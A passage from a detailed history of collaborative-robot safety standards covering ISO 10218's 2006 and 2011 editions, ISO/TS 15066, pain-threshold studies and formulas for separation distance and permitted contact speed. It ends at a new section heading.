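Haddadin and colleagues at DLR called the 2006 limits "quite restrictive, too undifferentiated". The researchers had an interest in looser limits, because the 2006 ones restricted the lightweight arm their institute had developed, but they also had crash tests to support their view.

They ran that arm into a crash-test dummy at speeds of up to two metres per second, eight times the speed limit. They then ran three KUKA robots, weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kilograms, into a simplified dummy head. They scored the impacts with the Head Injury Criterion, a car-industry measure based on the head's acceleration. Even the heaviest robot stayed in the "very low" injury range at two metres per second. Speed mattered most. Above a certain mass, a heavier robot did hardly any more harm, because a head that is free to move bounces away.

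A two-tonne robot may still be unsafe at that speed. Haddadin and colleagues pointed out that the criterion does not account for broken bones, and their simulations suggested that a heavy robot could fracture most facial bones at between 0.5 and one metre per second. Mass also mattered greatly when the person could not move away. In a simulated collision with a trapped chest at two metres per second, the lightweight arm exerted about 740 newtons and the heaviest robot more than 14,000.

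Even a slow, light arm could be dangerous in some positions. When an arm is almost straight, its joints can produce a very large force along its length, as a person pushes hardest with nearly straight legs. Haddadin and colleagues calculated that their arm could break a trapped person's upper jaw in this position. Collision detection would shrink the dangerous range from about 27 centimetres of travel to two, and an integrator could program the arm to avoid the rest.

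Sharp tools were another problem. Haddadin and colleagues cited experiments in which a knife pierced bare skin at an average of 76.5 newtons, about half the 150 newtons of static force that the 2006 standard allowed. That limit could therefore be too strict for a padded arm in an open space and far too lenient for an arm holding a blade. Because Part 1 defined the robot as an arm without a tool, no single force limit in it could account for this difference.

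### The 2011 edition removes the numbers

In July 2011 ISO published Part 2 together with a second edition of Part 1. The table below, based on Matthias's comparison, shows how the rules for the four methods in Part 1 changed.

| Method | 2006 edition | 2011 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored stop | Simple stop | Option to stand still under monitoring with the motors powered |
| Hand guiding | Speed set by risk assessment, up to 250 mm/s | Speed set by risk assessment |
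| Speed and separation monitoring | Speed set by risk assessment, up to 250 mm/s | Speed set by risk assessment, with enough distance to stop |
| Power and force limiting | 80 W dynamic power, 150 N static force | Values set by risk assessment |

The committee most likely dropped the speed limit because, as Matthias noted, a robot with enough separation could run at far more than 250 millimetres per second, "allowing productive applications". He gave no reason for dropping the power and force limits, but the DLR tests had shown that such limits matched the actual risk poorly, and the committee could now put requirements that depended on the tool and the task in Part 2.

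The 2011 edition referred readers to ISO/TS 15066 for guidance on power and force limiting, but ISO did not publish that document until 2016. Until then, an integrator could measure how hard a robot pressed on a sensor but had no agreed ISO value to compare the result with. The procedure from 1999 called for reducing the risk to an acceptable level but did not specify whether a given force, such as 100 newtons on the back of a hand, was acceptable.

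This was awkward for firms that had designed products to the old limits. Matthias told customers in June 2013 that existing solutions using 80 watts or 150 newtons were "no longer OK", because the transition period for the 2006 edition had ended on 31 December 2012. In Europe the change mainly affected new machines, since a manufacturer has to show conformity when it puts a machine on the market. A manufacturer could keep selling the same design, but it could no longer justify the design by citing the old limits. For more than three years after the transition ended, it had to justify its chosen force itself.

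German accident insurers offered a partial solution. They had published recommended limits in 2009 and revised them in 2011. According to *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, published by the insurers' umbrella organisation, DGUV, the values later went into ISO/TS 15066. The insurers derived the limits by analogy with those for closing edges, such as the edge of a powered door, and DGUV stated that robots met the protection goal only if firms followed the recommendations as well as ISO 10218. At the event where Matthias spoke, another speaker, Matthias Umbreit, reported that the insurers had already issued their first certificates for collaborative robots. Firms could therefore get an expert assessment, at least in Germany, but it was based on provisional limits.

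### Writing the rule before the practice

Safety standards committees normally collect methods already proven in practice. Fryman and Matthias observed in 2012 that the work on collaboration differed because the new functions were not yet "based on extensive practical use". Experts from companies, universities and research institutes were trying to develop the knowledge and write the requirements at the same time. Dave Smith, a committee member and safety specialist at Honda's Canadian manufacturing company, told Simard that drafting these parts of the standard was "almost like writing science fiction".

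Fryman and Matthias thought existing technology could support monitored stops and hand guiding, but that nobody could yet fully implement the other two methods the standard recognised. Speed and separation monitoring still needed better sensors, and power and force limiting needed a better understanding of what contact does to the body.

A practical argument for going ahead anyway was that firms were reluctant to experiment without a standard, so a committee that waited for experience would have had nothing to standardise. Nelson Shea argued similarly in an interview, *Roberta Nelson Shea Reflects on Role in Steering Development of Robotics Safety* (Contreras and Demaitre, 2023), that manufacturers won't pay to develop safety features if they see no market. In her view the committee "almost created a market before we had products for it", although this was "counter to what we are supposed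 to do in safety standards". She had once described the normal order as "Innovation leads, standards lag" in a talk quoted in Robotiq's *Safety Standards for Collaborative Robots Worldwide*.

Nelson Shea described the standard as the starting point for Universal Robots, which took part in the committee's work and launched its first arms between the two editions. The timing fits, but she had led the group and by 2023 worked for the company, so she was not a neutral judge. Her recollection that nobody was using robots this way also needs qualifying, because Colgate and Peshkin's machines had worked beside people at General Motors in the 1990s and DLR had built lightweight arms without waiting for a standard. The committee probably helped manufacturers sell an idea that researchers had already had.

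Writing early also led to mistakes and gaps. Nelson Shea said that the 2011 text explicitly required only two safety functions, although its writers believed they had required more. The text did not fit the new products well either. Universal Robots' *New ISO Technical Specification Is Another Positive Step* described the 2011 edition as focused on traditional industrial robots. In 2013 the committee was still debating whether a purely collaborative robot needed all the equipment of a conventional one, such as a switch between manual and automatic modes.

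The missing force limits were harder to add because the committee could not set them by discussion alone. Fryman and Matthias called the biomechanical data "still very scant". The University of Mainz had begun to measure the point at which pressure becomes painful. The UK's Health and Safety Executive paid for and published *Collision and injury criteria when working with collaborative robots*, a study of the evidence behind the limits in the draft specification.

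## Measuring when contact starts to hurt, 1996 to 2024

To set limits on force, the robot committee had to know how hard a machine can press on or strike each part of the body before it does harm. Most research on blows to the body came from the car industry, which wanted to prevent deaths and serious injuries. A robot arm that bumps someone's elbow is likely to leave a bruise at worst, and hardly anyone had measured such mild contact before the 1990s.

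### What crash tests left out

The Head Injury Criterion, which the DLR researchers used to score their robot impacts, illustrates the gap. An engineer calculates it by averaging the head's acceleration, in multiples of gravity, over a short interval, raising the average to the power of 2.5 and multiplying by the length of the interval. The score is the highest value that any interval gives. Haddadin and colleagues point out that it was mainly meant to separate life-threatening injuries from all others.

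Two earlier research teams had applied the criterion to robots but entered the acceleration in metres per second squared instead of multiples of gravity. Because the formula raises acceleration to a power, this mistake inflates a score about 300 times. Haddadin and colleagues corrected it. Their lightweight arm scored very low for injury to the neck and chest as well as the head. This is not very surprising, because car crash tests usually start at about 10 metres per second, five times the arm's top speed in their trials.

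Such scores leave out minor injuries such as bruises and cuts, as *Designing Optimally Safe Robot Surface Properties for Minimizing the Stress Characteristics* (Park, Haddadin and colleagues, 2011) noted. They also cover only the moment of impact, as DLR's *Safe Robots* (2007) observed, so they are poorly suited to clamping. Clamping accounted for most of the robot injuries in a report by the United Auto Workers, an American union.

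### Pain as a warning

Japanese researchers had started with mild contact. In *Human-Robot Contact in the Safeguarding Space*, Yamada (1997) proposed letting a robot touch people as long as the contact stayed within their pain tolerance, and gave the robot a soft covering. Yamada had published measurements of that tolerance a year earlier.

In *Evaluation of Human Pain Tolerance for Human-Oriented Robot Design* (1998), Ikeda and Sugimoto described experiments they carried out with Yamada and an engineer from Toyota. A compressed-air cylinder pushed a 10-millimetre-wide brass disc against 12 points on the bodies of 16 people. Each person pressed a switch when they reached the limit of what they could bear. The average limit ranged from 65 newtons at the most sensitive point to 146 newtons at the least sensitive.

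In a second experiment, 13 men received repeated blows to the arm and leg. They tolerated more force when the contact was shorter. This is why the standards later set separate limits for clamping ("quasi-static contact") and brief impacts ("transient contact").

Ikeda and Sugimoto rejected car-crash data because its limit was moderate injury, which is too severe for contact that may happen every day. Pain comes before injury, and people hardly get used to repeated pain. Their claim that pain also varies little between individuals is harder to accept. The lowest individual limits ranged from 13 to 46 newtons, depending on the point tested, and the highest ranged from 133 to 245 newtons, so at every point the most tolerant person withstood at least 2.9 times as much force as the least tolerant.

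### The German limits of 2009

The German accident insurers' research institute published their recommended limits in *Design of workplaces with collaborative robots* (BGIA, 2009). Under the guide, a collision must not cause a bleeding wound, a fracture or other damage to the skeleton, or anything worse than category 1, "minor", on the Abbreviated Injury Scale. The guide divided the body into 15 regions and gave each one limits for clamping force, impact force and pressure. The clamping limits ran from 35 newtons at the front of the neck to 220 at the thigh and knee.

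Force and pressure need separate limits because a corner concentrates the same force on less skin than a flat plate does. For the hand, BGIA allowed 135 newtons of clamping force and 60 newtons per square centimetre of pressure. A corner that touches one square centimetre of skin may therefore press with only 60 newtons. The permitted force grows with the contact area until it reaches 135 newtons at 2.25 square centimetres, and stays at 135 for larger areas.

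Behrens and Pliske (2019), in *Human-Robot Collaboration*, explain why both quantities can cause pain. Pain signals from the skin and the tissue beneath it converge in the spinal cord, which passes them on only when their sum exceeds a threshold. A few strong signals from under a sharp edge or many weak ones from under a broad surface can be enough.

BGIA took its limits from published studies and checked them with occasional laboratory tests, according to KANBrief's *Safe workplaces involving collaborative robots* (2010). Matthias Umbreit of the metalworking insurers told ABB's customers in 2013 that the literature contained no thresholds specific to robots. BGIA called its limits "orientation values" that future research might change. A figure such as 145 newtons for the side of the neck was closer to an informed estimate than a measurement.

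The guide also prohibited sharp edges wherever the robot might hit someone, called for extra protection for the eyes and other sense organs, and assumed that a company doctor had found the worker healthy. It did not cover collisions that someone provoked on purpose.

### One hundred people in Mainz

The insurers then paid the University of Mainz to measure pain directly. After a trial with ten people, the main study began in June 2012. Muttray, Melia and colleagues (2014), in *Kollaborierende Roboter* ("Collaborative robots"), tested 57 men and 43 women aged 18 to 66. All were healthy, and 40 worked in the metal industry.

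Each participant lay or sat on a test bench with the body part held still. An algometer pressed a plunger against the skin with a force that normally rose by five newtons per second, but by only two at the temple and the chewing muscle. The plunger's face was 14 millimetres square with slightly rounded edges, a shape the researchers chose after asking robot users. A thin film on the face recorded how the pressure was distributed. The participant pressed a button as soon as the feeling of pressure turned into pain. This point, the pain threshold, is lower than the limit of tolerance that the Japanese researchers had measured.

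The team tested 29 body sites in three rounds and made 12,047 measurements. Three rounds alone would give 8,700, so the total presumably includes a separate check on whether repeated measurements agreed. The table shows the results for two sites. The middle 80 per cent leaves out the most and least sensitive tenths of the participants.

| Site | Median force | Middle 80 per cent | Median peak pressure | Middle 80 per cent |
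|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 15 N | 9–26 N | 66 N/cm² | 34–182 N/cm² |
| Forefinger pad | 58 N | 35–102 N | 185 N/cm² | 84–341 N/cm² |

Fifteen newtons is about the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag. Most of the variation at any one body site came from differences between people. Men and metalworkers had higher pain thresholds on average, while age made little difference.

Muttray and colleagues counted 16 small bruises, about one for every 750 measurements, in ten of the 100 participants. All were on the pelvis, thigh or calf, and none appeared before the second round. The researchers concluded that the pain threshold is a safe limit for clamping in healthy people, but warned against simply applying it to people who are ill.

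The study covered only slow clamping by one fairly sharp object. In his 2013 talk, Umbreit listed two questions it would leave open. The first was what separate force limit to set for flat, padded surfaces, which may produce almost no pressure at any one point and still harm deep muscle or internal organs. The second was how far the limits could rise when contact lasted only a fraction of a second.

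### Why pain, and whose pain

The 2009 guide had used minor injury as its criterion, whereas ISO/TS 15066 based its new pressure limits on pain. Park, Han and colleagues (2019) explain why in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*. No accurate data on mild injury existed, and collecting it would have meant deliberately injuring volunteers. Pain also begins at a lower load than injury, so a robot that stays below the pain threshold should not injure anyone. Volunteers can press a button to stop a test when pain begins, whereas they would have no warning that a bruise was about to form.

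Pain thresholds vary so much between people that a limit based on pain also has to specify whose pain counts. The specification used the 75th percentile of the Mainz pressures. Three-quarters of the participants had thresholds at or below that value, so most people would already feel some pain at the limit. Preventing pain for everyone would have required a percentile near zero, and robots would then have had to touch people extremely lightly.

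Setting the limits at the 75th percentile of pain thresholds weakens the argument that they are safe because few volunteers bruised. Each volunteer in Mainz stopped at their own threshold, so the study did not test what happens when a more sensitive person receives a load at the 75th percentile. Such a person is probably still safe, since bruising usually takes a much higher load than slight pain does, but the Mainz data do not prove it.

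Most of the other limits in the specification still came from the literature. Behrens and Pliske describe the majority as provisional, because the committee had no complete set of measured values when it published. The Mainz pain measurements supplied the pressure limits for clamping. The force limits came from the earlier literature work and went back to a guide that had tried to prevent injury, so the specification used different criteria for pressure and force. The committee set the limits for impacts at twice those for clamping.

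### Checking the pressures

Park and colleagues repeated part of the Mainz study at Kyung Hee University in South Korea. They tested 90 men at 15 sites on the body, using a plunger with the same contact area. They left out the face, except for the forehead, because facial skin is thin. Average pain thresholds ranged from 65 newtons per square centimetre at a nerve in the arm to 196 at the back of the hand. Participants under 30 were more sensitive than older ones at every site, by up to a third, whereas the Mainz study had found little effect of age.

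A dermatologist examined 4,050 photographs of the skin taken straight after the tests. Dents and redness were common, but only three people had scratches, four in total, and no mark lasted until the next day.

The larger check took place in Magdeburg, Germany, where Roland Behrens and colleagues at the Fraunhofer IFF research institute worked with hospital doctors between 2015 and 2019. They tested 112 people in five groups. A control group of 11 went through the Mainz procedure with the same shape of plunger. On average, the Mainz pressures at the 90th percentile were 2.8 times as high as the control group's.

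The gap was widest on soft parts of the body. At the abdominal muscle, the 90th percentile pressure was 335 newtons per square centimetre in Mainz, 122 in South Korea and 49 in Magdeburg. The Mainz team also reported a force of only 36 newtons there, but applying its pressure figure over just one square centimetre would take 335 newtons, more than nine times as much. A sharp edge can concentrate pressure on a much smaller area, but the Magdeburg team expected such soft tissue to spread the load.

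The pressure film is a likely source of the trouble. It did not cover the whole face of the plunger, so both German teams had to estimate the missing readings. The Magdeburg team scaled its estimates so that they added up to the measured force, but it ran out of money for a computer simulation that might have shown whether they were right. A sample of eleven people is also very small. Even so, the Korean results were much closer to Magdeburg's than to Mainz's, although the Korean team had tested only men and had set the pain threshold at 4 to 5 on a ten-point scale, which is more than slight pain. Both choices should have raised the Korean values. The Mainz pressures are therefore probably too high for soft tissue, and limits based on them are probably too lenient. The Mainz forces are more reliable because the force measurement did not depend on the film.

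### Measuring impacts

The Magdeburg team also ran the first broad set of impact tests. A pendulum weighing 6.5 or 16.5 kilograms struck the strapped-down body part repeatedly until the volunteer said "stop". Each blow was 0.05 metres per second faster than the last, or 0.01 for the head, up to a maximum of 1.25. The threshold lay between the last two blows, so the researchers took the midpoint. Volunteers wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds through headphones, because people tense their muscles when they see a blow coming.

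The doctors started with the arms and legs and allowed tests on more delicate areas only after the first tests had gone well. They ruled out testing the neck muscle because a blow there might disturb vital nerves and make someone faint, so the limits for that muscle are still estimates. Nobody suffered even a slight injury in any of the tests.

For blunt contact, the team used a foam-covered disc 30 millimetres across. The table compares some of the resulting force limits with those of 2009. The measured values are the 75th percentile of the pain threshold for a workforce that is 70 per cent male.

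| Site | Clamping, BGIA 2009 | Clamping, measured | Impact, BGIA 2009 | Impact, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle (face) | 65 N | 40 N | 90 N | 70 N |
| Breastbone (chest) | 140 N | 80 N | 210 N | 110 N |
| Abdominal muscle (belly) | 110 N | 60 N | 160 N | 90 N |
| Thigh muscle | 220 N | 140 N | 250 N | 200 N |
| Back of the hand | 135 N | 150 N | 180 N | 250 N |
| Forefinger pad | 135 N | 150 N | 180 N | 390 N |

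As expected, the pain-based limits were lower than the 2009 injury-based estimates on the face and trunk, but they were higher on the hand, especially for impacts. The rule that an impact may be twice as strong as clamping held only roughly. For blunt contact, the measured ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.7 depending on the body site.

Sex made a clear difference at 14 of the 24 sites, including most of the trunk, arms and legs but few sites on the hand. The researchers built this into a formula for the limit:

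limit = e^(β₀ + β₁x) × (q / (1 − q))^α

Here x is the share of men in the workforce, q is the chosen percentile, and β₀, β₁ and α are fitted to the data for each body site and type of contact. For blunt clamping of the breastbone, β₀ is 3.61, β₁ is 0.64 and α is 0.30. At the 75th percentile, the formula gives about 80 newtons for a workforce that is 70 per cent men, about 51 for one that is all women, and just under 100 for one that is all men. By the same formula, a force of 80 newtons would be painful for about nine in ten women and six in ten men. The limit therefore depends on the assumed mix of workers, and a factory that employs mostly women would need a lower limit to give the same protection.

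*Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024) reports a smaller impact study by Kyung Hee University, with Fraunhofer IFF taking part. A 13-kilogram pendulum struck the upper arm and thigh of 37 men aged 19 to 32. The researchers left the limbs free to move, as in most real collisions. A wedge generally caused pain at a lower force than a rounded cylinder did. The wedge also reddened the thigh in two cases, but nobody had a bruise.

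The thresholds were higher than those in Magdeburg, where straps had held the limb in place, and lower than the impact limits in ISO/TS 15066. This fits the view that the specification's limits allow more force than it takes to cause pain, at least on these two muscles. The pressure film did not give reliable readings in such short contacts, so the researchers discarded the pressure data. Magdeburg's impact pressures came from a similar film, so they also deserve some caution.

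The 2024 study defends the 75th percentile on the grounds that its participants suffered only a few mild injuries. This has the same flaw as the Mainz argument, because each of these men also stopped at his own threshold.

### Are pain limits too strict?

The main complaint about pain limits is that they make robots slow. Pain is the first measurable level above discomfort, and the Magdeburg team expected limits at that level to reduce productivity. Small earlier studies suggested that bruising and swelling begin at roughly three times the load at which pain begins. Because the peak force of an impact rises roughly in proportion to speed, a limit based on bruising might let an arm move about three times as fast, a large difference for a firm deciding whether a robot is worth buying. The Magdeburg researchers called for a wider discussion about allowing slightly more severe contact in future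 standards, for example up to the onset of injury.

There is little evidence for the factor of three, though. When the Magdeburg team published its results, only one pilot study had examined the onset of injury in several people. The bruises in Mainz are also evidence against it. Ten people there bruised from loads they had stopped themselves at the first sign of pain, so the margin between pain and injury at those sites was much smaller than a factor of three, at least after repeated tests. All the studies excluded people with relevant health problems, whereas a real workforce includes people who bruise easily or take blood thinners. And since a limit at the 75th percentile already lets most people feel some pain, contact at three times that limit would hurt nearly everyone.

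The complaint is strongest for the hands, which are usually the part of the body closest to the robot. The measurements for the hands would justify higher impact limits than those of 2009, even with pain still as the criterion. The measurements for the belly and chest support lower limits, because those of 2009 exceeded the measured pain threshold. It therefore makes little sense to call the limits as a whole too strict or too lenient.

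The acceptable load also depends on how often contact happens. A worker might reasonably accept a small bruise from a fault that occurs once in ten years, but not a painful knock several times a shift. Matthias showed a draft scheme along these lines in 2013. It set the pain threshold as the highest load for normal design and considered allowing loads up to minor injury when a single component failed, though his slide had a question mark beside the second limit. DGUV likewise describes both pain and the onset of injury, meaning swelling or a small bruise, as possible criteria. Which one applies depends on the risk assessment.

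## How ISO/TS 15066 turned body limits into speeds and distances, 2016

ISO/TS 15066, published on 15 February 2016, gave integrators a way to work out how fast a robot may move and how close to it a person may stand, neither of which they could get from a force limit alone. It has one formula for the distance at which a robot must begin stopping, another for the speed at which it may hit a person, and limits for twelve regions of the body.

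### What the specification added

Nelson Shea counted only about eight pages on collaborative operation in the 152-page robot standard of 2011. ISO/TS 15066 had 33 pages on that subject alone. The committee wrote it because firms wanted much more guidance, according to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* (2016), a report on one of her talks.

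The contact limits help explain why ISO published 15066 as a technical specification and not as a full standard. Its introduction calls collaborative operation "a developing field" and warns that the values for power and force limiting will probably change in later editions. Only the clamping pressures came from new measurements, made in Mainz. The other limits were older estimates, and a full standard would have given them more authority than they deserved. ISO also put the limits in an informative annex, so a firm that claims conformity has to limit contact but may, in principle, use other numbers if it can find evidence to support them.

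Much of the main text covers what the integrator should consider in the risk assessment. The firm that will use the robot should take part in that assessment. For every foreseeable contact, the integrator has to work out which part of the body the robot could touch and whether it could trap that part or only knock it. The integrator should also consider tiredness, reflexes, deliberate misuse and the effect of repeated contact.

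Some requirements apply to every collaborative application. A person in the shared space must be able to stop the robot with a single action or have a clear way out. If the control system detects a fault in its safety functions, the robot must stop and stay stopped until someone restarts it from outside the shared space. A password or something similar must protect the safety settings, and the controller must show an identifying code that changes whenever the settings do, so that anyone can check whether someone has changed a limit.

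The specification also allowed a collaborative robot's pendant to omit the enabling switch if built-in limits on speed, force or range gave enough protection during programming and repair and could not be switched off. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guidance sheet from the German accident insurers, concluded that this exception would rarely apply, because somebody normally has to change those limits when setting up or reprogramming the robot and needs the switch while doing so.

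### How far away a person must be

Speed and separation monitoring depends on a "protective separation distance", the shortest distance allowed between a person and any dangerous moving part. The arm can't normally measure how far away a person is, so the integrator adds an "external observer system", such as a set of laser scanners (Marvel and Norcross, *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*).

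The formula adds up everything that can shrink the gap before the robot is still:

S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

The table explains the terms, following *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021). In its worked example, a robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and then needs 0.3 seconds and 15 centimetres to brake.

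| Term | What it covers | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| S_h | Person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 m/s × (0.1 s + 0.3 s) | 0.64 m |
| S_r | Robot's travel before it starts to brake | 1 m/s × 0.1 s | 0.10 m |
| S_s | Robot's travel while braking | from the robot's data | 0.15 m |
| C | Intrusion distance: how far a hand or arm can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | from the sensor's data | 0.20 m |
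| Z_d + Z_r | Errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot | from the equipment's data | 0.10 m |
| S | Protective separation distance | | 1.19 m |

Integrators assume a person moves at 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk, when the sensors can't measure the person's actual speed. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods* (Bricher and Müller, 2025) gives a higher assumed speed of 2 metres per second for distances below half a metre. This is presumably because a hand can reach out faster than a person can walk.

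More than half of the 1.19 metres comes from the person's own movement, so slowing the robot helps mainly by letting it stop sooner. If this robot ran at half the speed and braked just as hard, it would need 0.15 seconds and about 4 centimetres to stop, and the total would fall to 0.79 metres. Even a barely moving robot would need a gap of about half a metre, because the reaction time, the intrusion distance and the position errors stay the same. With this equipment, people could work near the moving robot but could not take a part from its gripper unless it stopped first.

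An integrator may fix the distance once, using the worst case for every term, or let the controller recalculate it as the person and the robot move. Either way, the robot often slows down unnecessarily. Himmelsbach and colleagues point out that the usual sensors can't distinguish a person from a driverless trolley, so the robot reacts to both the same way.

A robot can also combine two of the methods. When somebody comes too close, it keeps working but slows to a speed at which contact is acceptable. Bricher and Müller tried this with a depth camera and neural networks that located people or parts of their bodies. The robot finished its task up to 15 per cent faster than with conventional safety equipment, though they describe the work as a feasibility study, not a certified safety system.

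### How fast a robot may hit somebody

Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) reconstruct the formula for contact speed step by step in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. The formula starts from a simple model of a collision, in which the robot is a single mass, m_R, moving at speed v, and the body part is another mass, m_H, at rest. A spring of stiffness k between them represents the soft tissue.

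When the robot makes contact, the spring compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up. The force is greatest when the spring is shortest, which happens when both masses are moving at the same speed. Because momentum stays the same, that shared speed is m_R × v / (m_R + m_H). The two masses together now have less kinetic energy than the robot had before the collision, and the difference is in the spring. It works out as:

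energy in the spring = ½ × μ × v², where μ = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H)

The quantity μ is the "reduced mass". It is always smaller than either of the two masses, and close to the smaller one when they are very different. A spring pushing back with force F holds an energy of F² / 2k. Setting the two energies equal, with F as the highest force allowed, gives the highest speed allowed:

v = F / √(μk)

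To use the formula, an integrator needs the robot's effective mass. The specification defines this as half the mass of the arm's moving parts plus the full mass of the payload, meaning the tool and the workpiece. An arm with 20 kilograms of moving parts and a 2-kilogram payload therefore has an effective mass of 12 kilograms.

If this robot hits a hand that is free to move, the force limit is 280 newtons, double the clamping limit of 140 that DGUV gives for the hand. DGUV also gives the hand a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, or 75,000 per metre. *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) reports the specification's figure for the mass of a hand as 0.6 kilograms. The reduced mass of the robot and hand is 0.57 kilograms, so the robot may move at up to 280 / √(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.35 metres per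 second.

The chest has the same force limits as the hand, and its tissue is only a third as stiff. But the chest counts as 40 kilograms, so the reduced mass of the robot and chest is 9.2 kilograms and the permitted speed is only 0.58 metres per second. Unlike the lighter hand, the chest is too heavy to move away with the robot before the force builds up.

The next table gives the main limits for all twelve body regions. The forces and pressures are from DGUV and match those in the specification, and the masses are from Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi. The last column applies the formula to the same 12-kilogram robot, using the force limits for impacts.

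| Body region | Clamping pressure (N/cm²) | Clamping force (N) | Impact force (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Mass (kg) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skull and forehead | 110–130 | 130 | 130 | 150 | 4.4 | 0.19 |
| Face | 110 | 65 | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.13 |
| Neck | 140–210 | 150 | 300 | 50 | 1.2 | 1.28 |
| Back and shoulders | 160–210 | 210 | 420 | 35 | 40 | 0.74 |
| Chest | 120–170 | 140 | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.58 |
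| Abdomen | 140 | 110 | 220 | 10 | 40 | 0.72 |
| Pelvis | 210 | 180 | 360 | 25 | 40 | 0.75 |
| Upper arms and elbows | 190–220 | 150 | 300 | 30 | 3 | 1.12 |
| Lower arms and wrists | 180–190 | 160 | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.22 |
| Hands and fingers | 190–300 | 140 | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.35 |
| Thighs and knees | 220–250 | 220 | 440 | 50 | 75 | 0.61 |
| Lower legs | 210–220 | 130 | 260 | 60 | 75 | 0.33 |

ISO/TS 15066 gives some body parts a mass that differs from their actual weight. It counts the thigh and lower leg as 75 kilograms, the weight of the whole body, because a person standing on a leg can't pull it back. The pressure and force limits both double for impacts, except on the head and face.

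The permitted speeds are reliable only if the body limits used to calculate them are. The later tests in Magdeburg found a pain threshold of 110 newtons for a blunt blow to the breastbone, far below the 280 that ISO/TS 15066 allows. Using 110 newtons in the formula would lower the permitted speed for the chest from 0.58 to 0.23 metres per second. For the back of the hand, the Magdeburg figure of 250 newtons would make little difference.

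Under the formula, halving the robot's effective mass from 12 to 6 kilograms raises the permitted speed by a third for the chest but by only 2 per cent for the hand. The formula would allow even an extremely heavy robot to hit a free hand at 1.32 metres per second, which is plausible only if nothing is behind the hand. Zanella and colleagues note that a heavy robot keeps most of its energy after such an impact and can then throw the body part aside, which the formula doesn't cover.

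### Heads and sharp tools

The specification requires the integrator to prevent all contact with the head, throat and neck, even though the neck's permitted speed is as high as 1.28 metres per second. This is partly because a general limit can't protect the most delicate places. The face has a force limit of 65 newtons and a pressure limit, but researchers measured the pressure limit on the chewing muscle, so it isn't a useful guide to what an eye can withstand. DGUV insists that the eyes and larynx must never be a point of contact.

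Excluding the head also makes sense commercially, since a robot that might touch a face would have to move at only 0.13 metres per second. Integrators can use safety-rated boundaries in the controller to keep the arm low, plan its path so that edges point away from the operator, and put up a transparent guard where a risk remains. Nelson Shea warned that telling workers not to lean over the table isn't enough. DGUV accepts that a layout can't always rule out head contact. In that case the integrator has to make the contact as unlikely as possible and measure it, so the limits for the forehead and face are still of some use.

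A sharp tool reaches the pressure limit long before the force limit. On the back of the hand, the clamping limits are 140 newtons and, at the more sensitive of the two sites, 190 newtons per square centimetre. A metal edge that touches a tenth of a square centimetre may press with only 19 newtons, about the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. If the robot stops only at 140 newtons, the pressure under that edge will be more than seven times the limit. No speed is acceptable for real blades and points, and the specification tells integrators to avoid such contact.

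An application has to respect both the force limit and the pressure limit, however large the contact area is. The force limit matters more when the surface is padded, and it also has to keep the person from being knocked over. Zanella and colleagues appear to be mistaken when they suggest that an integrator who knows the contact area could raise the force limit in proportion, so that twice the area would permit twice the speed. They believe the tabulated forces assume a contact of one square centimetre or less, but DGUV traces them to a separate review of 180 publications on injury.

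### Testing an installation

Few integrators can rely on the formula alone, so they also measure the force and pressure of contact. They usually use a force gauge mounted on a spring, which they choose to match the stiffness listed in the table for each body region. A layer of rubber-like material on top imitates the skin and flesh, and a pressure-sensitive film shows how the load spreads. Tiny bubbles in the film burst on contact and leave a stain, which a scanner converts into pressures.

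The integrator clamps the gauge where a hand or an arm could be, runs the robot into it and records the force over time. DGUV recommends at least a thousand readings a second, because the peak may last only a few hundredths of a second. In a clamping test, any brief peak at the start must stay below the impact limit, and the sustained force must stay below the clamping limit. DGUV wants the gauge fixed in place so the results are repeatable, even when it represents a body part that could move away. A fixed gauge can't recoil, so the measured force is probably too high in those cases.

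The test covers the worst case the safety functions permit. If the program normally runs slowly but no safety-rated function enforces that speed, the integrator has to test at the highest speed the robot could reach. The application fails if it exceeds either limit. The first remedy is to lower the speed and the force at which the robot stops. If the pressure is still too high, the integrator has to change the design, for example by rounding an edge, adding padding or fitting a softer gripper.

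According to DGUV, the decisive case in most applications is a tool or workpiece trapping a hand or forearm, and when a test fails, it is usually because the pressure is too high. DGUV therefore considers large, heavy or angular workpieces unsuitable for this kind of collaboration. The results hold only for the installation as tested. A new program, a different part, a collision or worn brakes can change the forces, so the owner has to check them again.

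Measurements can differ greatly from the formula. In *Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Additional Padding*, Schneider, Seizmeir and colleagues (2021) tested a robot made by Yaskawa, which employed several of them. Its effective mass was 35 kilograms, including a 6-kilogram steel shaft in the gripper. They hung a gauge from a crane and weighted it to imitate a shoulder. They then ran different parts of the robot's arm into it, raising the speed in steps of 10 millimetres per second until a measurement exceeded a limit.

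The force formula gave a top speed of 520 millimetres per second. In practice, a small rounded cap on the elbow stayed within the limits up to about 900, and the forearm up to 750. But the hard edge of a larger elbow cap broke the pressure limit at 70 millimetres per second, leaving a permitted speed of 60. Covering that edge with five millimetres of neoprene raised the permitted speed to 720. The researchers had calculated a limit of 415 millimetres per second for the bare edge from its pressure, about seven times the permitted speed. They had assumed a contact area of about one square centimetre, but the load probably fell on much less.

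The swinging gauge and the film both add some error, and the test used only one robot. Still, an edge that wasn't sharp reduced the permitted speed by more than 90%. A buyer also can't know the final speed until the cell is built, even though that speed determines whether the robot will earn back its price.

### Is a briefly trapped hand clamped?

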